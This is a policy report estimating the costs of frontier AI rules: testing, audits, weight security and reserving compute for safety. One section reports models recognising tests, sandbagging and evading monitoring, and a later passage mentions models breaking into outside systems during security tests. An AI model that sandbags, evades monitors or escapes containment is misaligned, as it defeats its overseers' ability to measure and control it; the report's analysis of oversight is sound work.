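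Longer tasks also make human baselines more expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks the models complete half the time. If a hypothetical task takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, the human attempt costs $4,000 and the model's about $120. One attempt at each of 100 such tasks would cost $400,000 with experts and about $12,000 with a model. Evaluators may therefore have to accept fewer human comparisons or rely on estimates of how long people would take.

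Methods for shortening tests help less with agents than with older question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing needed for one older benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in how models ranked. For agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* achieves a reduction by a factor of 2 to 3.5 by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This works for ranking products but suits safety testing poorly, because the discarded tasks include the hardest ones, where a new and dangerous ability would first appear.

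### Models that notice tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately perform worse to hide an ability. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates, and that its written reasoning did not always show this. About 30 pages of its system card cover whether the model notices tests or grading and whether it underperforms on purpose.

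To check for this, researchers look for activity inside the model that corresponds to awareness of being tested, suppress it, and run the test again to see whether the behaviour changes. The second run at least doubles the computing for that test, and someone has to analyse the difference. In the high case, doubling the automated tests would add $3 million, and doubling the developer's staff time as well would add another $7.2 million. The total would be about $28 million, or 0.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

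Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less reliable shortcut. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, but that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Evaluators may still need more expensive methods to rule out undetected underperformance.

### More frequent releases

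Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 three weeks after the one for Mythos 5. It assessed Sonnet 5's overall risk even though the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable models. In July, Anthropic published a card for Opus 5 that included a new set of election tests, and in September it reran its cyber tests for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

A developer that tests ten models in a year, builds new tasks once and runs at most one laboratory trial would spend about $9 million to $153 million. The high figure includes the full value of the two EU lots and assumes that every release gets the same scrutiny as a new frontier model, which would be unusual for minor updates. The range equals 0.08% to 1.3% of Anthropic's 2026 spending on computing for training, research and internal use, if the second half of the year matches the first half's minimum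 of $5.9 billion.

METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is a more promising way to evaluate misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. Its first such report covered the most capable internal models at four companies and how those companies used and monitored them. Under this approach, the cost would depend less on the number of releases, although a developer would still need to test each new model for misuse before releasing it to the public.

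## What independent audits cost

An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks a company. Suppose a developer's safety framework says the company will not release a model before testing whether the model can help make biological weapons. An evaluator runs that test, and an auditor then checks that the developer tested the version it released, that the result reached the person responsible, and that the release decision followed the framework. Most of the cost of an audit is therefore paying people to read records and interview staff.

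Auditing and testing overlap when an auditor repeats a developer's tests to check the reported results. If an outside evaluator's work serves both purposes, adding the full price of an audit to the full price of testing counts that work twice.

### What an auditor must see and do

The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, it covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and summaries of internal-use risk. The deadlines for incident reports are in a different section, but auditors will have to look at incidents because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

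The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs. The report also lists everyone who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

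A framework with 50 specific commitments takes longer to audit, and therefore costs more to audit, than one with ten vague ones. This gives developers a small financial reason to make fewer or vaguer commitments.

Levi and colleagues note that skipping the audit counts as a violation. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which could be less than the auditor's fee, so the higher penalties for later violations and the bad publicity probably matter more. Levi and colleagues also suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, which would add a year of costs that the law does not require.

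The EU has no yearly compliance check equivalent to the Illinois audit. The AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, according to CSIS. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. These evaluations are mainly model tests, so they would supply evidence for an Illinois audit but could not replace it.

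### California's auditor laws and embedded evaluators

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one. The first requires the state to publish criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The second creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. Auditors will pay a yearly registration fee, which the state has not yet set, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

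These laws add nothing directly to a developer's costs. Auditors may pass on the registration fee to developers, and the ban could reduce competition among auditors. SB 813 gives developers a reason to buy an audit voluntarily, because a court may consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. California must try to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, so one audit might satisfy both California and Illinois. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the Californian laws are a first step towards audit requirements.

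In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to host outside evaluators inside their companies. Embedded evaluators can watch staff make a release decision, which a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct from records. Two full-time evaluators at $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society assumed for outside experts, would cost about $1.5 million a year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes a federal requirement that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

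Embedded evaluators could make a yearly audit cheaper by collecting evidence throughout the year. But people who spend years inside a company may come to depend on its goodwill, so an auditor would still need to check their work.

### Three comparable services

Frontier AI audits have no settled market price. The existing service closest in legal form is the yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act, which very large online platforms and search engines must pay for themselves. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties, including a duty to assess systemic risks, and the platform publishes the report. These reports are more useful for estimating the work involved than its price. The audits also cover subjects such as advertising and content moderation, which need different experts from those a frontier AI audit needs.

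Financial audits have the best price data, because companies listed in the United States disclose what they pay their auditors. The largest technology companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year. A fee of $30 million, chosen for illustration, would be 0.24% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Financial auditors of a global company examine transactions and subsidiaries in many countries, while a frontier AI auditor has fewer records to check but needs scarcer expertise to interpret them. The financial fee is therefore more useful as a rough ceiling than as an estimate.

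Security certification is at the low end of the cost range. A certifier checks a company's controls against a published standard such as ISO 27001, typically for between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand dollars. This is a reasonable comparison for the part of an audit that covers the protection of model weights, but a poor one for the rest, because the certifier does not have to judge whether a developer's biological tests were good enough.

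### Published estimates for frontier audits

The cost range between a security certificate and a large financial audit is too wide to be very useful. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), offers narrower figures. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 to argue that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

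The paper divides audits into four levels by how much confidence they provide:

| Level | How the auditors work | What they could still miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept most of the company's statements; several weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Rely mainly on direct evidence; several months | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
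| 3 | Have full access and monitor continuously for years | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Assume the company may actively try to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An Illinois auditor has to say whether the company followed its framework in practice. A level 1 audit cannot establish that, so the duty seems closer to level 2, at $1 million or more. However, the law does not name a level, and an auditor could read "substantially complied" in a way that requires less work. Illinois also covers only catastrophic risks, whereas the paper's audits extend to problems such as addiction to AI, so an Illinois audit of the same depth could cost less than the paper's figure.

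The paper calls its prices loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". At $3,000 a day, the level 1 price pays for 100 to 200 days of work, or three people for about seven to thirteen weeks. At the same rate, $1 million pays for four people for four months. Both amounts of labour are plausible for the work described. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify technology, so they know the costs, but they may also benefit from a larger market for audits.

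The price estimates for levels 3 and 4 are the least reliable. According to the paper, level 3 is very difficult today and level 4 is infeasible, so nobody has yet bought an audit at either level.

### A range from headcount and daily rates

The auditor's fee can be estimated with a simple formula:

fee = number of auditors × working days × daily rate

The developer's staff also spend time finding documents, answering questions and checking the draft report for errors. The table prices their time at $2,000 a day, the same rate as the $10,000 a week used earlier for testing staff, with an assumed 21 working days a month. The headcounts and durations are also assumptions.

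| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 3 for 2 months | 6 for 4 months | 15 for 6 months |
| Daily rate | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Auditor's fee | $0.25 million | $1.5 million | $7.6 million |
| Developer's staff | 2 for 2 months | 5 for 4 months | 20 for 6 months |
| Cost of their time | $0.17 million | $0.84 million | $5.0 million |
| **Total** | **$0.42 million** | **$2.4 million** | **$12.6 million** |
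| Share of $500 million revenue | 0.08% | 0.47% | 2.5% |
| Share of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

AVERI's budget gives a rough check on the lowest rate. It sought $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, an automated news summary. That is about $464,000 per person per year, or $1,840 per working day. AVERI researches and promotes audits, so this figure reflects its running costs rather than a price it charges. A commercial firm would add a profit margin and insurance.

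Computing adds little to the cost of an audit unless the auditors repeat many tests. Running 40 automated tests once each would add $380,000, at the $9,500 per run used in the high estimate for testing.

A company with exactly $500 million in revenue is unlikely to face the high case, since it would probably have fewer models and fewer staff to interview. The middle case is a noticeable but affordable expense for it. For Anthropic, even the high case is only about 0.1% of its operating expenses in 2025.

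A larger share of the cost is incremental for audits than for testing or frameworks, because a yearly compliance audit with a public report is new work for most developers. If the embedded evaluators become permanent, developers would spend some of this money even without the Illinois law, so the law's incremental cost would fall.

### Too few qualified auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the supply of auditors is a serious problem. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit, and the paper recommends that lead auditors hold none. Auditing five large developers would occupy ten auditors full-time for a year in the middle case and about 38 in the high case. Those numbers are small for an accounting firm but large for a field in which AVERI planned a staff of 14.

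Independence rules make the shortage worse. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm that audited all five developers for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 20% of its revenue from each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit. Alternatively, large accounting firms, which have many other clients, could hire specialists as subcontractors. The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and training academic researchers, though both would take time.

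A shortage of auditors raises their daily rate. Doubling the middle-case rate to $6,000 would raise the total from $2.4 million to $3.9 million. Liability could also raise fees, since a small auditor might be sued over a report that lowered a developer's share price. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, but warns against rules that leave nobody liable for harm. If there are too few auditors, some developers might be unable to comply at any price. The EU Code has an exception for developers that search for an auditor and fail to find one, but the Illinois audit clause does not.

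### Leaks of trade secrets

An auditor who sees unredacted safety records could leak them, deliberately or by accident. Developers may also worry about sharing an auditor with a competitor. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises, sign confidentiality agreements and follow limits on note-taking and copying. Companies already give sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under similar terms.

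Technical protection is less mature. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute that lets both sides of an evaluation keep their information private. So far it has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Secure rooms, devices and supervision cost money, though some of that is staff time already in the table. The risk of a leak also has an expected cost, which could be as large as the auditor's fee. To use invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1 million a year. Tighter restrictions would reduce that risk but lengthen the audit. If the middle-case auditors needed an extra month because they could not take notes away, their fee would rise by $378,000.

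### Box-ticking

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the auditor registry because the field lacks objective standards. Its representative, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", Citizen Portal reported. In Illinois, a developer with a weak framework could easily pass its audit, since the auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework, not whether the framework is strict enough.

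*Frontier AI Auditing* draws a different conclusion from the same concern about quality. It proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States, which was created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It also proposes replacing the system in which developers choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again.

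A superficial audit wastes the money spent on it but adds no further cost, and it may be the cheapest kind to buy, so a low price would be weak evidence that the law is efficient. Inspecting auditors would add to the cost, whether developers paid through higher fees or taxpayers funded the new inspection body. If inspection raised the middle-case fee by a tenth, each developer would pay about $150,000 more a year.

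## What it costs to secure frontier models

Security may be the most expensive frontier AI duty because it changes how a developer builds and works. Writing a report doesn't require changes to a data centre, but protecting model weights from the most capable thieves can require a different kind of building and different chips. It can also require more staff and slow down research.

Model weights attract thieves because they contain the results of everything a developer spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

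### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels according to the attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
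| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The difference between the last two levels is large. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which builds on RAND's levels, describes a level 4 attacker as a team of about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. A level 5 attacker has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A defender might need to spend more or less than the attackers' budgets to stop them.

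California and New York require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but neither state specifies how secure the weights must be. Under the EU Code, signatories set a security goal that includes the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. The cost of these duties therefore depends mostly on the level of security a developer chooses.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to level 3. Others have made no public commitments on security. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. This was a personal estimate, since developers do not publish their levels. The task force brings together AI companies, data centre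 operators and security specialists. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledges that current best practice falls short of level 5.

### What level 5 would change

The task force published a first draft of a level 5 standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the measures that take years to prepare.

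The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rules require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances with two interlocking doors. They generally prohibit windows and wireless devices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says common data centre standards rarely recommend enough radio shielding outside classified sites.

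Two people with the highest of five internal clearances would also have to be in the protected areas at all times, and anyone without that clearance would need an escort to enter. Keeping one extra person on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or more than four full-time employees. At the $10,000 a week assumed earlier for testing staff, that costs about $2.2 million a year, so 20 such positions would cost about $44 million a year.

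The chips would need built-in protections that current commercial chips only partly provide. Manufacturers take years to develop such features, so a developer that wants them by the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 has to influence chip designs well before then.

The network would be the largest change for researchers. It would have no internet connection, and the weights would sit in a more isolated part where nobody could write and run code interactively. Every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it could run there. These restrictions would also apply to some safety research, such as interpretability work that examines a model's weights directly. The draft lets AI systems run experiments elsewhere on the closed network with fewer checks, which would reduce delays.

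Each isolated area would have to fit inside one facility, and large amounts of data would have to be moved between facilities on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. A developer that relies on distributed training would then need a single site with enough power, which could cost far more than the shielding.

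Running a finished model is easier to secure than developing a new one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build level 5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Researchers change their software constantly and could not work under the same restrictions.

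AI companies also have secrets besides weights to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, which people can pass on in a short conversation. A company can lock weights in a building, but to protect know-how it has to limit what its researchers tell each other, which could slow research even if its data centres are already secure.

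### Published figures and a gigawatt example

There seems to be no public estimate of how much level 5 security would add to the cost of a data centre. The nearest figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that proposes government-owned level 5 facilities. It expects full-scale construction to need "tens of billions in funding". That is the total cost of the facilities, including everything an ordinary data centre would need.

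Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to run. Because an ordinary data centre of that size already costs tens of billions, IFP's figure is compatible with security adding half the cost or almost nothing.

Confidential computing, one ingredient of higher security, uses hardware to keep data and models hidden from the company that operates the machine. *Confidential AI*, by the consultancy Creative Strategies, gives a working estimate that its price in regulated industries is 20% to 30% above that of standard computing. That premium would add $28 million to $42 million to the $140 million rental price of a 10^26 FLOP training run. However, the premium reflects what customers will pay, which may be well above what the protection costs to provide, and confidential computing covers only a small part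 of level 5.

Without a published premium, the best available guide is a simple calculation:

added cost = cost of the data centre × share that needs protection × security premium

Each 1% that security adds to the total cost of a $38 billion data centre comes to $380 million. That is about 21 times the high estimate for testing one model and 30 times the high estimate for a yearly audit. But testing and audits are recurring costs, while the $380 million is paid upfront. Spread over four years, the chip lifetime used earlier, it is $95 million a year, or 0.75% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Buildings last longer than chips, so the yearly cost of better walls would be lower.

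The premiums and shares in this table are hypothetical.

| Security premium | 10% of the site protected | Half protected | All protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $38 million | $190 million | $380 million |
| 5% | $190 million | $950 million | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | $760 million | $3.8 billion | $7.6 billion |

The cost of security depends as much on the share of a developer's computing capacity that needs protection as on the premium for protecting it. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer decide which models are capable enough to need level 5, and their main use case is a company whose AI systems do most of its research. A developer could secure its research cluster to level 5 and serve older models to customers from ordinary data centres. If it also served its best model from ordinary data centres, it would have to accept weaker protection for that model's weights.

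Construction delays could add as much to the cost as materials. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If the loss is proportional to size, a one-gigawatt site loses over $400 million for each month of delay, slightly more than a 1% premium would cost. The Carnegie estimate concerns slow permits and grid connections, but security work that delayed the opening would have the same effect.

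Building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The task force therefore wants developers to prepare now, so that they can switch to level 5 within about six months of deciding to. If preparation added 2% ($760 million) to the cost of a gigawatt site, and refitting the finished site added 10% ($3.8 billion), preparing early would be worthwhile if the chance of needing level 5 were above 20%. The break-even probability would be lower if the refit also forced the site to close for months.

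### Lost research time

The largest cost of strong security may be slower research, and nobody seems to have measured it at a frontier developer. Staff time is the smaller part of that cost. If 500 researchers each lost five hours a week to approvals and code checks, the lost time would cost the company about $30 million a year, at the same $10,000 per researcher per week.

Security would cost far more if it left chips idle or poorly used. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends at least $11.8 billion a year on computing for training, research and internal use. If security made this computing 10% less productive, the loss would be about $1.2 billion a year. A loss of just over 3% would cost as much each year as a one-time 1% premium on a gigawatt data centre.

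These figures could be too high, because a company can queue other work while researchers wait for approval. They could also be too low, because they leave out the sales a developer loses if a less careful rival releases a better model first. AI systems that write and check code might speed up approvals, though someone would then have to secure those systems too.

Responding to a suspected breach has a similar cost. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an incident. Stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour wastes $4.8 million a day, so security staff would face pressure to keep it running while they investigate. A rule that required a shutdown after every serious alert would make false alarms expensive.

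### What developers would buy anyway

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their models, so much of their security spending is not a cost of the law. This is especially true at the lower security levels, where, according to RAND's work on algorithmic insights, the measures match best practice that most developers may already follow. A law that required level 2, or perhaps level 3, might add little beyond the cost of proving compliance.

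Voluntary spending is likely to stop short of level 5 because the developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. IFP and IAPS both make this argument. If a hostile government used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, the victims would bear most of the loss. IFP adds that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind competitors that do not.

In an example with invented figures, better security lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $500 million in lost business and cost everyone else $5 billion. The security is worth $40 million a year to the developer and $400 million a year to others. If it costs $95 million a year, the developer will not buy it voluntarily, although the total benefit is more than four times the cost. A law requiring it would have an incremental cost of the full $95 million a year. But if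 a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the security would be worth $160 million a year to it, and the law would have no incremental cost because the developer would already have bought the security.

The probability of theft is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Companies may also choose not to disclose breaches. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

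OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. They gave up computing time to improve their safeguards, which suggests that they value security beyond what the law requires. There seems to be no public breakdown of what they then spent, so the pauses don't show how much security they would buy voluntarily. The incidents also involved models escaping, whereas RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against the two to overlap substantially, so money spent on containing models should also give their weights some protection.

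Other dangerous industries have faced the same gap between private and public benefit. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. Of the options the study compares for AI, government-enforced standards offer the most security but burden industry the most, while self-regulation imposes no burden but leaves protection uneven. The study ranks these burdens from low to high but does not estimate their cost in dollars.

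If a common standard slowed every American developer's research by 5%, none would fall behind another because of it, though all might lose ground to foreign companies outside the law. The costs of wasted computing and extra construction would remain. Governments could pay some of these costs, as IFP proposes, on the grounds that the public receives most of the benefit. This would lower developers' compliance costs but not the total cost of security.

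## Company safety budgets and proposals to reserve compute for safety

Developers also pay for safety research that no law requires. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines this research as work that makes models less likely to cause harm, including alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability and testing. The research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train stronger models, so a safety budget is partly a decision about how to divide a company's computing power. Some researchers want the law to reserve a minimum share of that computing power for safety, which would cost developers far more than the paperwork, testing and audits that current laws require.

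### What developers have disclosed

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. According to Gan, the estimate covers a single week and relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At least $5.9 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. If that spending continued at the same rate all year and 6% of it went to safety, the safety share would cost about $700 million, more than four times the high estimate for testing ten models. But one week is a weak basis for a yearly figure, because a large training run or a round of tests before a release could change the share a lot.

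Information about staff is just as patchy. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had about 25 members in May 2024 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). At the $10,000 per person per week assumed earlier for testing staff, a team that size would cost about $13 million a year.

In 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Their time would cost $78 million a year at the same rate, or about 0.2% of the company's operating expenses if spending continued at the pace of the first nine months. Anthropic was already paying these engineers, so it gave up their product work rather than spending more on salaries. Some of their new work also has commercial value, since customers want a reliable service whether or not the law requires one.

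*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, counts publications to estimate safety's share of research. One commenter objected that frontier developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. The count therefore probably overstates safety's share of the research these companies do.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't set a safety budget. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company downplayed its willingness to pay real costs for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, the filing doesn't reliably show what Anthropic would spend voluntarily.

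### Why no audited figure exists

American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense but have no separate category for safety. Anthropic's filing doesn't show what share goes to safety either, because the company manages its computing as one pool. Gan concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need to check a safety share.

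Even with better records, someone would have to decide which spending counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do something its users did not intend, but it also makes the model a better product. A difficult cybersecurity test can reveal a danger and also show engineers which skills to improve. Software that monitors a model while customers use it could count as safety spending or as part of the cost of serving them.

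A team's budget can also change even when its work does not. Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved the superalignment team's researchers into its wider research arm after the team's leaders quit. The separate team's budget would then fall to zero even if every researcher continued the same project. A law that rewarded a high safety share would give companies a reason to label as much work as possible as safety.

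### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023 and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its work. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount in the company's quarterly compute budgets, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips.

The wording left the size of the promise unclear. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first, with most of the total in the final year. The first reading would be four times as much computing as the second.

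The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If it had grown at that rate since the pledge, the fifth of the 2023 amount that would have fulfilled the pledge would have been 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three, in 2026.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Neither this report nor Kahn's cites published usage records. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources supported this account and said the problem worsened after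 the board briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development. OpenAI may therefore have moved some of its safety spending instead of cutting it. It also lost people who could have done the research. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

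### Proposals for a minimum share

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. These budgets include salaries as well as computing. Ethical use is also broader than the catastrophic risks covered by the American state laws, so a developer might meet part of the target with work it already does on problems such as bias.

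*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes regulating when developers may build models above a given level of capability. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. According to Gan, the proposal would require developers to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for transparent safety research, limit which model they may use for research, and set a monthly ceiling on risk. The minimum for customers would also restrain capability research, because developers can't use the chips that serve customers for research at the same time.

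The Institute for Progress proposes that regulators first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the policy would give it incentives to move computing and staff to serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. Until then, the policy would not require it to move anything.

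None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires companies to devote a minimum share of their money or compute to safety. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 also sets no minimum, but it commits them to monitoring, internal controls and independent audits.

The table applies the shares to Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, doubled to give a yearly rate. It applies OpenAI's 20% to current compute, which is more demanding than the original pledge.

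| Measure | Spending it applies to | Amount in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week, 6% | $11.8 billion for training, research and internal use | $0.7 billion |
| OpenAI's 20%, applied to current compute | $17.9 billion for all compute and infrastructure | $3.6 billion |
| One third of research and development | $11.8 billion, without salaries | $3.9 billion |
| Testing ten models, high estimate | Not applicable | $0.15 billion |

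If Anthropic already spends 6% on safety, raising that share to a third would shift another $3.2 billion of computing a year to safety, about 21 times the high estimate for testing. Anthropic would lose the sales or research progress that this computing would otherwise have produced, but it would not necessarily pay more for chips, so most of the cost would not appear in its accounts as a compliance expense.

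Safety researchers might also struggle to use so much compute well. A fifth of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 would have been $1 billion, or $40 million for each member of a 25-person team. A developer that had to meet a minimum immediately might run expensive experiments of little value while it hired more people.

A law reserving compute for safety would need larger penalties than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. That amount covers about half an hour of Anthropic's computing at the 2026 rate, so paying the fine could cost less than complying. Regulators would also need to see how developers use their chips. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell training from inference, but telling safety research from capability research is harder.

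The main argument for making a minimum compulsory is competition. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. A minimum for all American developers, like a common security standard, would keep them from falling behind one another.

### Who gives up the compute in Gan's model

If regulators want more compute for safety, it has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two in a model of a hypothetical "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate coding, ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, one developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

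The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some risk builds up for every month that a model of a given capability exists, and some comes from each further gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Gan adds up the risk over the takeoff period and converts the total, H, into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

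At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

Reserving compute for safety by reducing service to customers doesn't delay new capabilities. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but capabilities arrive later. Halving research's share would extend the takeoff period by 4.1 months. The extra time lets safety knowledge accumulate before more dangerous models arrive, but the world also spends longer exposed to each model along the way.

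Gan compares the sources of compute by how much risk each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The result depends on whether customers can use the research chips once capability research ends. If they can use all of them immediately, their share of compute jumps to 95%. They would then lose a lot of service if research finished later, so it is better to take compute from customers during the takeoff period. If the chips suit only research, customers stay at 45% and lose much less from a delay, so capability research should also give up compute. Customers are the better source if their share after the takeoff period is above 63.5%, and capability research is better if it is below.

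In the baseline case, customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months of average service. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of compute, so a constant customer share would be:

45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35.2%

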